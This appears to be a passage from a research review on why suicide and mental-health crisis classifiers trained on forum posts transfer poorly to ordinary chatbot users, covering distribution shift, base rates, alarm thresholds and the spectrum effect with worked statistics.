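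*MATCHA* (2026), a dataset of Chinese social media posts, provides similar evidence from outside the support forums. It includes posts from communities for particular disorders and posts from users' wider timelines. Classifiers did better on the community posts but relied more heavily on explicit terms there. A chat about work or mathematics more closely resembles the timeline posts. *MATCHA* emphasizes that its benchmark predicts membership of these groups rather than a clinical diagnosis.

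Hassan compared datasets in which people had judged whether each post expressed distress with datasets labelled automatically from a stated diagnosis, a community or keywords. Adding information about wording to a classifier that used features of style, such as sentence rhythm and negation, lowered average F1 by 0.072 where people had judged the posts but raised it by 0.020 where the labels were automatic. Words that helped to identify the diagnosed group thus made distress harder to detect. The contrast also appeared within Twitter alone, so differences between platforms can't fully explain it. However, the overall result was not statistically significant in a more conservative check.

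### Three kinds of distribution shift

A classifier that works on a forum may fail on a chatbot because of distribution shift, a difference between the two sets of data. The joint distribution P(x, y), where *x* is the text and *y* is whether its writer is in crisis, can change in several ways.

If the training data and chatbot conversations differ only in their inputs, the distribution of texts, P(x), changes, while the chance of a crisis given a particular text, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, chatbot users write long exchanges about prime numbers that never appear on a depression forum. A classifier that had learned the correct relation between text and crisis would still estimate the risk correctly, but one trained without similar examples has to extrapolate from dissimilar text.

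If only the base rate differs between the training population and ordinary users, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. People in crisis make up a smaller share of ordinary users but write the same way. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but its precision falls.

In the last case P(y | x) changes, so the same words mean something different. "Depression" in a support forum usually refers to the writer's mood, but a chatbot user who types it may be doing homework on the Great Depression. Role-play can have the same effect, because a character's despair may not be the user's. Ernala and colleagues found a change of this kind. Words about the body made a prediction of schizophrenia more likely in the classifier trained on the support organisation's followers, but slightly less likely in the one trained on patients.

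These problems need different remedies. Wider sampling can help with unfamiliar inputs, and a company can adjust its threshold for a different base rate. But if the relation between words and condition has changed, training the classifier on more forum posts will only make it more confident in the wrong relation. Message B combines these problems, because its subject is unfamiliar and its high spirits, which on a forum usually indicate that someone is well, may be a symptom.

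### What happens when a classifier meets new people

Ernala and colleagues studied this question in 2019 by building four classifiers, each with its own comparison group. One was trained on the support organisation's followers, one on people who stated a diagnosis, one on the 153 of those statements that psychiatrists judged genuine, and one on patients. They then tested all four on 20 patients and nine healthy people who were in none of the training data. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

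| Training data | AUC on similar data | AUC on the new patients and controls | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Stated diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Stated diagnosis judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. It flagged a larger share of the healthy people than of the ill ones, apparently because it responded to talk about mental health. One healthy person, for example, had joked about using a phone "in day mode because I am mentally ill". The classifier built on psychiatrist-approved statements flagged more patients than the one built on patient data, but only because it flagged almost everyone. It still missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

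With only nine healthy people, none of these figures is precise. The test also favoured the patient classifier, whose training data came from the same study. About 99% of the posts from patients and their controls came from Facebook, while the other classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, so the change of platform may explain part of the failure.

The experiment complicates the idea that distress classifiers favour people with a psychiatric history. The three online classifiers failed even though everyone they should have flagged had a confirmed diagnosis. Their training data had selected people who talk publicly about mental illness. The patient classifier's result doesn't settle whether clinical data would help ordinary users, because that classifier was also tested only on patients and healthy people.

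Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, tested depression classifiers on social media platforms other than the ones they were trained on and also found a substantial loss of accuracy. They identified confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate performance. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, describes the same problem in classifiers trained on Reddit and applied to Twitter or clinical text.

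Newer software has not removed the problem. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four language classifiers on 35,556 social media posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. Average AUC was between 0.983 and 0.987 on similar posts, but fell to between 0.637 and 0.703 on Reddit comments and to between 0.596 and 0.611 on Twitter. The drop on Reddit occurred even though the best of the four classifiers had already been trained on data from that site.

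This drop makes the classifiers look worse at detecting distress than they are. The new posts were labeled for emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, so that sadness became depression and annoyance became stress. A classifier that correctly treats an irritated comment as normal is therefore scored as wrong. The test posts were also much shorter, averaging 14 to 19 words instead of 118, and the mix of conditions was different. The experiment combines all three kinds of shift, so it can't show how much each contributed.

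Its most practical result is that further training on 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 tweets raised AUC by 0.216 on average, though some of this gain must come from learning the new definitions. A chatbot company could likewise label some of its own conversations, but the right ones are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so a random sample of 600 users would include about one. If the company instead searches with keywords or its existing classifier, it will again find mostly people who speak in the expected way.

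Some of what a classifier learns from at-risk people does apply to others. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a classifier trained on data from people who had stated a diagnosis of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. It reached an F1 of 81% at recognising stress in Dreaddit, a dataset of posts about everyday pressures as well as trauma and anxiety. People under strain apparently share some language whether or not they have a diagnosis. This is good evidence against the claim that at-risk data are useless for everyone else. It is weaker evidence about mania, because people who post about stress generally know that something is wrong, and people with mania may not.

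*Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data* (Liu, Biester and Mihalcea, 2023) came closer to the problem of the first episode by training depression classifiers only on posts that people had written before their diagnosis. With many types of classifier, this improved results on a separate group whose depression status came from a survey rather than from what they had said online. The finding supports the shortcut explanation and offers a way to avoid the shortcut. But everyone who supplied positive examples later received a diagnosis and mentioned it in public. None of these transfer experiments used ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

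### Do general language models avoid the problem?

A company can now build a detector without thousands of forum posts by giving a general language model a written definition, such as "signs that the user may be manic, including little need for sleep and unusually grand plans", and asking whether a conversation fits it. The model has learned about mania from textbooks, memoirs and other sources, so it may recognise message B even though no forum member wrote anything like it. If so, the bias in small labelled datasets would matter much less than it did in 2019.

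Huynh and Pham's experiment is the most direct support for this view. GPT-5.6-luna, which was not fine-tuned on the posts, lost 8.6 points when Huynh and Pham deleted the condition names, while the fine-tuned Qwen model lost 25.4. The two models differ in size and design as well as in training, so the experiment can't show that fine-tuning caused the difference. GPT-5.6-luna also gave an unusable answer for 15% of the posts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the original posts, but Huynh and Pham did not test it with the names deleted. Every post came from a mental health forum, so the experiment measured how well models tell one forum from another, not how well they find one person in crisis among many who are well.

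Other studies support parts of the argument. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) found that general models without task-specific training generalised well across datasets at detecting whether depression was present, but did poorly at grading its severity. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) reports that classifiers transferred better when they were designed to rely on the symptoms in a standard depression questionnaire. This suggests that an explicit definition helps even without a large general model.

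Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-LLM*, led general models through a structured analysis of clinical interviews. Without extra training, these models beat specialised ones trained on labelled data. But *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* cites work showing that many models tested on DAIC-WOZ, one of the two sets of interviews used in *Dep-LLM*, get their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions instead of the participant's answers.

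In *DepressLLM* (2025), however, small models specialised in mental health text did better than GPT-3.5-turbo, Phi-4 and Qwen3 working from instructions alone. Those general models are now old or comparatively weak, so this is little evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

A more serious objection is that general models also miss people who don't speak plainly. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models in 17 caregiving scenarios. On average, they detected 36.9% of explicit statements such as "I want to die", but only 13.8% of indirect signals, such as stockpiling pills. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 58.3% of explicit statements and 31.2% of indirect signals. These scores are provisional and were assigned by another AI model, and Transluce's tests suggest that newer models handle obvious crises much better. But no developer had fine-tuned the four models to recognise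 members of a suicide forum, so their weakness with indirect signals must have another cause, and replacing the training data would not necessarily fix it.

A written definition can also leave people out. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists wrote and revised four safety checks for chatbot replies. The checks cover crisis resources, referral to a professional, medication doses, and encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating. None of them forbids encouraging a delusion. A model that applied these rules perfectly could let a chatbot praise the discovery in message B, requiring at most that the reply include a referral.

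The model they used, Llama-3.3-70B, also didn't follow the rules perfectly. As a judge, it called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When asked only whether the resource was there, it answered correctly for 54 of those 55. Models can evidently recognise a fact and still misapply a definition that depends on it. Llama still raised fewer false crisis alarms than a stricter system that applied the rules mechanically, 28.4% against 48.1%.

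Even a detector that needs no labelled data for training needs some for testing, and these data can also come from forums. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) uses a language model to detect acute crises in patients' messages. The detector was tested on 40 Reddit posts, taken from forums such as r/SuicideWatch and r/psychosis to stand in for patients' messages. It correctly labelled all ten harmless posts "no crisis", but only 77% of the posts given that label were harmless. This means that 13 posts received the label and the detector missed three of the 30 crises, even though most of the crisis posts came from forums named after the writer's problem. The paper describes this as a slight tendency to raise false alarms, but the figures imply a tendency to miss crises.

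## Rare events, alarm thresholds and where the cases come from

In that test, 30 of the 40 posts described a crisis. Crises are far rarer among a chatbot's ordinary users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At such a low rate, even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms, and a company that wants fewer has to require stronger evidence before it acts. The service can then miss people who show only faint signs of distress, whatever data it used for training.

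### Why most alarms can be false

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all users the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 150,000 people, are in crisis. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 135,000 of them and misses 15,000. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99.85 million users, or 998,500 people, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. With 99.9% specificity and the same sensitivity, the false flags drop to 99,850 and about 57% of flags are correct. In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects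 one person in 10,000 and concludes that useful sensitivity requires tolerating some false positives.

So the difference between 99% and 99.9% specificity matters a great deal, and small tests can't measure specificity that precisely. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* reports that OpenAI's moderation model wrongly flagged one of about 900 simulated non-crisis messages, a specificity of 99.9%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 99.4% to 100%. In the imagined service, that range corresponds to between almost no false flags and about 600,000 a week.

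The non-crisis messages were also easy to classify, since they were about things like appointments and insurance. On messages from the suicide and self-harm part of an NVIDIA safety dataset, the specificity of OpenAI's model was only 89.9%. The specificity of Verily's own filter fell from 99.2% on the simulated messages to 85.9% on the NVIDIA ones. In the study's projection, if one message in 200 were a crisis, 38% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct based on its results on the simulated messages, but only 3% based on its results on the NVIDIA messages. The figure for a real chatbot is probably between these, because most chats have nothing to do with self-harm.

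### Building and judging a classifier when cases are rare

Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, explain why rare outcomes cause problems both when researchers build a model and when they evaluate it. Their main example is suicide, which kills fewer than 1% of people in most populations.

Researchers need enough cases to build a model. Suppose a risk factor doubles a 1% risk. Detecting this reliably takes over 5,000 people if half of them have the factor, and over 14,000 if only a tenth do. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten outcomes per risk factor examined. Fanshawe and Fazel cite an American study that examined 2,978 factors with 222 suicide events, far fewer than the nearly 30,000 the rule requires.

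The same arithmetic gives chatbot companies a reason to prefer data from at-risk users. If 1% of users with a psychiatric history were in crisis, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 10,000 of them to find 100 cases. If the rate among users with no known history were 0.1%, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 100,000 to find as many, even if they recognised every case.

Judging a model remains a problem even with more data. One useful measure is the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is the number by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a case. Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise a 1% risk to 10%, and 99 to raise it to 50%. They consider such values unrealistic for suicide prediction and suggest using a model only alongside other clinical assessment.

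Their pessimism applies only partly to distress classifiers. A model that predicts suicide within a year has to rely on indirect facts such as age and diagnosis, whereas a classifier may read a message in which someone says they will kill themselves tonight. Few people who are well write that in earnest, so such a message can be very strong evidence. The Verily filter's results imply a likelihood ratio of about 124 on the simulated messages, where 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly. On the NVIDIA messages the ratio was only about 7. With a base rate of 0.15%, about 16% of flags would be correct at the higher ratio and about 1% at the lower. A low base rate is therefore much less of an obstacle to identifying users who state their intentions than those who only hint at them.

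### What a higher threshold removes

Facebook had this problem when it began scanning posts for suicidal thoughts. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains that the company sent only posts that scored high enough to human reviewers, and wanted few false reports so that reviewers could reach people quickly. According to another Facebook source (2018), an early model flagged too many harmless posts, such as jokes about homework, to be a useful filter.

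Facebook could reduce false alarms by also analyzing the comments under a post, where a friend's "Are you OK?" suggested that the threat was serious. A private conversation with a chatbot has no such comments. The chatbot's developer can use earlier chats or a better model, but if it does neither, it can only cut false alarms by raising the threshold.

An invented example shows who then goes undetected. Among the same 100 million users, 91% of the people in crisis say so plainly and 9% only hint at it. Scores within each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The average plain case scores four standard deviations above the average user who is not in crisis, and the average faint case scores two above.

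| Specificity at the chosen threshold | False flags | Plain cases flagged | Faint cases flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 998,500 | 95% | 37% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 99,850 | 82% | 14% | 53% |
| 99.99% | 9,985 | 61% | 4% | 89% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% makes the classifier miss about one in seven of the plain cases it had been catching, but nearly two in three of the faint ones. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 76%. Over half of the flags would now be correct, however, so anyone who looked only at the flags would see a large improvement.

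A classifier may miss vivid signals as well as faint ones. The manic message about prime numbers, for example, may get a low score because the training data contained nothing like it.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence. In the study, language models labelled posts as suicidal or not, using either an "ultra-sensitive" prompt or a conservative one. The Reddit posts came from r/SuicideWatch, where the suicidal posts were mostly explicit, and from r/teenagers, which supplied the non-suicidal posts. A language model wrote the 1,605 implicit posts, which conveyed suicidal thoughts indirectly. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, given that half the Reddit test posts were non-suicidal.

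| Model and prompt | Mostly explicit posts detected | Implicit posts detected | Non-suicidal posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ultra-sensitive | 99.98% | 99.00% | about 82% |
| GPT-5, conservative | 89.88% | 56.14% | about 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ultra-sensitive | 99.66% | 97.88% | about 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini, conservative | 93.43% | 97.51% | about 7% |

The cautious prompt lowered GPT-5's sensitivity by 10 points on explicit posts and 43 on implicit ones, which is consistent with the bell-curve example. GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity on implicit posts barely fell, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The implicit posts were long, averaging about 420 tokens (words or pieces of words), and may have contained more clues than a passing hint in a chat. The experiment is also only an approximate test of a higher threshold, because changing the prompt changes what the model looks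 for as well as how much evidence it needs to flag a post.

### What false alarms cost

A lower threshold would recover some of the faint cases. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which evaluates AI judges of chatbot safety, argues that a screen should err in this direction, because a false positive only requires a second look from a human, while a false negative leaves a user unprotected. This is convincing for the study's 3,000 test items. In the imagined service with 99% specificity, though, spending five minutes on each of 1.13 million flags would take about 94,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 2,400 people.

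The company could skip the review and respond automatically, but then users bear the cost of its mistakes. How low the threshold should be depends on how harmful the response is when it goes to the wrong person. The standard rule in decision theory is to act when the estimated probability of a crisis is above

harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + benefit of a correct alarm)

If a helpline banner does 99 times as much good for a person in crisis as it does harm to someone else, a 1% chance of crisis is enough to justify showing it. If the ratio for a message to a relative is only three to one, the company should wait until the chance is 25%.

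Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, use this kind of reasoning to defend models with a low positive predictive value. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care, which found that safety planning and follow-up calls were worth the money if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. That is about 124 false alarms for each correct one. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, was 1.7%. A value of 12% is well above both thresholds. But Seyedsalehi and Fazel say a low value may be acceptable provided that being labelled high-risk does no harm.

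The harm a false alarm can do depends on the response to it. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists stigma, needless confinement, violent encounters with police and even an increased risk of suicide among the possible results of AI prediction. Some of these are unlikely when a chatbot only shows a phone number, and OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. A mistaken message to a friend or parent is a more realistic worry. OpenAI acknowledges that its Trusted Contact notifications may not always reflect what a person is experiencing.

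False alarms could also make later crises harder to detect. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) quotes a critic who feared that people worried about a police visit would stop speaking openly. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond the Flag* that an excessive response can deprive someone of a safe place to disclose suicidal thoughts and discourage them from seeking help later. If they are right, a threshold that seems more sensitive at first may lead people to disclose less, leaving the classifier with less evidence of later crises. These arguments are plausible, but neither work measures how often false alarms have these effects.

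Krishnan and colleagues propose matching the response to the level of risk instead of raising a single alarm. Someone who wishes they did not exist might need a supportive conversation and a safety plan, while someone with a method and a date needs urgent help. Referral to crisis services is one mild response, and since January 2026 California has required operators of companion chatbots to provide it to users who express suicidal thoughts.

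Software is not yet good at grading the severity of suicide risk. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch into four levels of severity, and Krishnan and colleagues converted the scores of OpenAI's moderation model into the same levels. The model put 21 of the 54 posts with passive suicidal thoughts or significant distress into the most severe level, which covers attempts and imminent danger. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the psychiatrist's written criteria, did better overall, with an average F1 of 0.562 across the four levels, compared with 0.395 for OpenAI's model. Claude may have had an advantage because the same psychiatrist wrote the criteria and labelled the posts. No method had an F1 above 0.324 for the passive level, where a mild response matters most.

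### How low-risk users can produce most of the cases

In his 1985 paper "Sick individuals and sick populations", the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at low risk may produce more cases of disease than a small number at high risk. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* calls this one of the most fundamental axioms of disease prevention and finds the pattern in heart disease, stroke and several other major illnesses.

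In a hypothetical population of one million chatbot users, 5% have a psychiatric history and a 1% risk of a crisis over some period, which gives 500 cases among 50,000 people. The other 95% have no known history and a 0.1% risk, but there are 950,000 of them, so they produce 950 cases. About two-thirds of all cases come from the low-risk group, even though a person with a history is ten times as likely to have a crisis.

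The result reverses when the relative risk goes above 19, because there are 19 people without a history for every person with one. With the low risk still at 0.1%, that means a risk above 1.9% for users with a history. More generally, if *h* is the share of users with a history, the two groups produce equal numbers of cases when

relative risk = (1 − h) / h

If 20% of users had a history, the break-even relative risk would be 4. If 1% did, it would be 99. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on what counts as a history. Including anyone who ever took an antidepressant makes the group large and lowers the break-even point, while counting only people with an earlier psychotic episode makes the group small and raises it.

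Fanshawe and Fazel note that very large relative risks are rare in epidemiology, so 19 seems a high threshold, but some conditions may exceed it. First episodes of psychosis are rare and relapses are common, so an earlier episode could raise the risk of another by far more than a factor of 19. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that when many cases arise in a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be the more efficient strategy. No public data give the relative risk for crises during chatbot use, so Rose's argument shows only that ordinary users could be the majority of cases.

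If users without a history make up most of the cases, they will also make up most of the cases a classifier misses, even if it is equally sensitive for both groups. With 80% sensitivity in both groups, the invented population would have 100 missed cases among users with a history and 190 among users without. Differences in sensitivity between the groups would change this ratio.

*How many future dementia cases would be missed* found that a screening programme for people at high risk would miss most future cases. It also cites a study of four risk scores in which 84% to 91% of cases arose among people classed as normal-risk when the cut-off was set to minimise false positives.

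Rose's remedy was to lower risk across the whole population. For a chatbot, that could mean a change that reaches every user without having to identify who is at risk, such as the break reminders ChatGPT shows in long sessions. But according to *Combating Disease Mongering*, Rose warned that such measures expose everyone to possible side effects while offering each person only a small chance of benefit.

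### The penalty for having no known history

A company might respond to false alarms by taking a user's history into account. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a study of safety in mental health chatbots, recommends lower crisis thresholds when a user's history suggests elevated risk. Users without such a history would then face a relatively higher threshold.

Bayes' rule gives the amount of extra evidence needed to flag a user without a history. Suppose a service flags anyone whose estimated chance of being in crisis is at least 10%. In the invented population, a user with a history starts at 1%, so the service flags them if their message is at least 11 times as common among people in crisis as among others (a likelihood ratio of 11). A user without a history starts at 0.1%, so the ratio must be at least 111. If both send the same message, with a ratio of 50, the estimated chance is 34% for the user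 with a history and 5% for the other, and the service flags only the first.

Using history in this way is statistically sound if the risk estimates are right, and it can catch more people in total without raising more false alarms. The table below compares two systems on the one million users, again with bell-curve scores. People in crisis score three standard deviations above everyone else on average, whether or not they have a history. One system uses the same score threshold for everyone, and the other flags anyone whose chance of being in crisis, given both history and score, is above about 1.5%.

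| | Same score threshold for all | History taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught among 500 with a history | 375 | 456 |
| Cases caught among 950 with no known history | 712 | 685 |
| False alarms, users with a history | 495 | 2,485 |
| False alarms, users with no known history | 9,490 | 7,500 |

The system that uses history catches 54 more people overall but 27 fewer of those with no known history. This loss is modest because the text is strong evidence in both groups. It would be larger if ordinary users' messages were harder to interpret. Users with a history are better protected, but they also get five times as many false alarms as before.

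ChatGPT already makes limited use of earlier chats through its safety summaries. OpenAI reports that adding this context improved safe responses by 39% in its difficult test cases on suicide and self-harm, with no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats. The summaries may have an effect similar to changing a numerical threshold, though OpenAI does not describe them that way.

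## Why a sensitivity figure does not carry over to a new mix of cases

In the invented population of one million users, 500 people with a psychiatric history and 950 without were in crisis. The examples so far assumed that the classifier was equally good at recognising crises in both groups. If it is worse at recognising them in users without a history, a sensitivity figure measured on one mix of the two groups will be wrong for a different mix.

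Overall sensitivity is an average over the groups, weighted by the share of cases that each group supplies:

overall sensitivity = sum over groups of (share of cases × sensitivity in that group)

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the people in crisis who have a history and 50% of those who don't. Suppose also that 90% of the cases in its test set come from people with a history, which is plausible given where labelled examples come from. Its sensitivity on the test set is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%. In the population, it catches 450 of the 500 people with a history and 475 of the 950 without, which is 925 of 1,450, or 64%. Of the 525 people it misses, 475, or about 90%, have no known history.

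The table repeats the calculation for smaller gaps, with sensitivity for users with a history fixed at 90%.

| Sensitivity for users with no known history | Figure from the test set | Sensitivity in the population | Share of misses with no known history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| 70% | 88% | 77% | 85% |
| 50% | 86% | 64% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, real sensitivity falls by 26 points but the overall test figure falls by only four, so a developer who looked at the overall figure would hardly notice. Splitting the results by history would be of limited help, because a test set of 200 crises would include only 20 from ordinary users. If the classifier caught ten of those, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be between 30% and 70%.

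In the top row the mix makes no difference, so the argument depends on whether sensitivity actually differs between the groups, and we can't determine that from invented numbers.

### The spectrum effect in medicine

A test's sensitivity can change with the mix of people being tested. Ledley and Lusted held that it depends on the nature of the disease but not on the population, according to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*. But in 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people, whether ill or well. Later writers called this problem "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because tests naturally perform differently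 in different groups even when nobody has made a mistake.

A test's sensitivity depends on what share of the ill people are close to the cut-off, because many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale and every measurement has some error. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. A person whose true level is 7.1 can easily get a reading of 6.9, but a person at 12 almost never will. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, which would appear more sensitive in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only days pregnant.

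A condition's rarity does not by itself lower a test's sensitivity. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, 20% of people were ill in each of two populations, but sensitivity was 85% when everyone fell on a single bell curve and 98% when the ill formed a separate cluster well away from the cutoff. In practice, though, a population with fewer cases often has milder ones too, and a test moved from hospitals to general practice typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity.

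Correcting for the base rate doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, a family doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and specificity, figures that come from hospital patients. If 10% of his own patients with cold symptoms have one, he would expect 78% of positive results to be right. In the general population the test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, so only 50% are right.

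The effect is common but far from universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, and in about a third of them accuracy varied significantly with prevalence.

Distress also varies in severity, and a test set of unmistakable clinical crises resembles the antenatal clinic. It is less clear whether ordinary users' cases are closer to the borderline. Some users may be in the first days of an illness that someone who had been through it before would recognise. But the Danish student had no history and ended up in an emergency department, so a first episode is not necessarily mild.

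### Depression questionnaires and people already diagnosed

Screening for depression has a problem closely parallel to that of distress classifiers. Doctors use short questionnaires to find depression that nobody has noticed, so studies of the questionnaires' accuracy should exclude people who are already diagnosed or being treated. In *Risk of bias from inclusion of patients who already have diagnosis*, Thombs, Arthurs and colleagues (2011) examined 197 studies from 17 systematic reviews. Only eight studies reported excluding such people, and none of the reviews mentioned the possible bias. Thombs and colleagues expected the already diagnosed or treated patients to be more severely ill on average, which would make the questionnaires look more sensitive than they are in use.

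Their worked example uses a questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and 74% specificity in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed, so about 27% of positive results are correct. They then suppose that doctors have already identified half of the depressed patients and that the studies overstated sensitivity by ten points, which lowers the share of correct positives to 14%. Most of this drop comes from the lower base rate. Removing the known patients while keeping sensitivity at 85% would lower the share to about 15%, so the assumed loss of sensitivity accounts for only a point or two.

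Thombs and colleagues had not measured that loss, so they cited reviews of other medical tests. In one review, studies that compared severely ill patients with healthy people overstated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 4.9. (This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds among the well.) An error of that size could make a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity appear to have about 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Researchers who train a classifier to tell posts on a suicide forum from posts about travel use a very similar design.

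Research practice changed slowly. Rice and Thombs (2016), in *Risk of Bias from Inclusion of Currently Diagnosed or Treated Patients*, found that five of 89 newer studies had excluded already diagnosed or treated patients from at least one analysis. Nassar, Levis and colleagues found that 18 of 106 studies from 2018 to 2021 had done so.

Small studies that calculated accuracy with and without patients already in treatment had different results. According to Rice and Thombs, excluding these patients lowered sensitivity by about 10% in a study of 100 women with cancer. In a study of 113 women with breast cancer, excluding them did not change sensitivity, but the share of positive results that were correct fell from 21% to 7%.

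The largest check goes against the original worry. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. The PHQ-9 asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered a person in the past two weeks. In studies that compared it with a clinician-style interview, it had 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity at the usual cut-off. Among people known to have no current diagnosis or treatment, sensitivity was unchanged and specificity rose to 89%. The result is more credible because Thombs, whose hypothesis it goes against, was a senior member of the team.

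A moderate difference could still have gone undetected. The team compared the 603 untreated people who had depression with all 1,528 depressed participants, including those same 603. Even if everyone else had been in treatment and the questionnaire had been ten points more sensitive for them, the published comparison would have shown a gap of only about six points, and the margin of error on the overall sensitivity runs from 79% to 89%. But a 40-point gap like the one in the invented example would have been very hard to overlook.

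This is the best evidence that a test can work about as well on people whom nobody has identified as ill. It may not apply to a distress classifier, because everyone who takes the PHQ-9 answers the same nine questions. A man who has never thought of himself as depressed can still report poor sleep. A classifier has only what he types, and he may not mention his sleep when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

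Negeri and colleagues also found that the definition of a case mattered more than treatment status. The sensitivity of the PHQ-9 at the same cut-off was 64% instead of 85% when studies used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can conduct. These interviews lead to more diagnoses of depression, and the PHQ-9 misses many of the extra cases. The definition of a case also greatly affects the results of crisis detection tests.

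### One moderation model on two test sets

OpenAI's moderation model flags text and images that fall under 13 policy categories. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, the study from the health company Verily, the model's sensitivity varied much more between the two datasets than its specificity did. In October 2025, the model caught 41.9% of the crisis messages in Verily's simulated set and 88.2% of those in the NVIDIA set.

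Much of this gap comes from the kinds of crisis each set includes. The NVIDIA messages concern suicide and self-harm, while Verily's 900 crisis messages cover eight kinds of crisis in roughly equal numbers, plus mixtures of them. The next table shows the share of each kind that OpenAI's model flagged for any reason.

| Kind of crisis in Verily's set | Flagged by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|
| Violence towards others | 92% |
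| Self-harm | 70% |
| Suicide | 68% |
| Abuse | 49% |
| Substance misuse | 35% |
| Eating disorder | 27% |
| Psychosis | 21% |
| Neglect | 10% |

On suicide and self-harm alone, the model's sensitivity was about 69%. Different categories therefore explain about 27 percentage points of the 46-point gap in sensitivity between the two sets. The Verily researchers expected some of this variation because OpenAI's categories don't include psychosis or neglect.

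The remaining 19 points could reflect a different mix of cases within suicide and self-harm, but the sets also differ in other ways. Language models wrote Verily's messages, while people wrote the NVIDIA ones. Some of Verily's messages use slang such as "relief lines" for self-harm scars. A few of the NVIDIA messages are very long, which gives a classifier more evidence to use. The clinicians for each set may also have distinguished crisis from non-crisis differently. The study doesn't separate these influences.

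Indirect wording explains little of the poor result on Verily's set. Only about 80 of the 900 crisis messages were ambiguous, and OpenAI's model missed 523. Even if it missed every ambiguous message, it still missed at least 443 of the roughly 820 direct ones. A filter designed to detect something else can miss a delusion even when someone describes it plainly.

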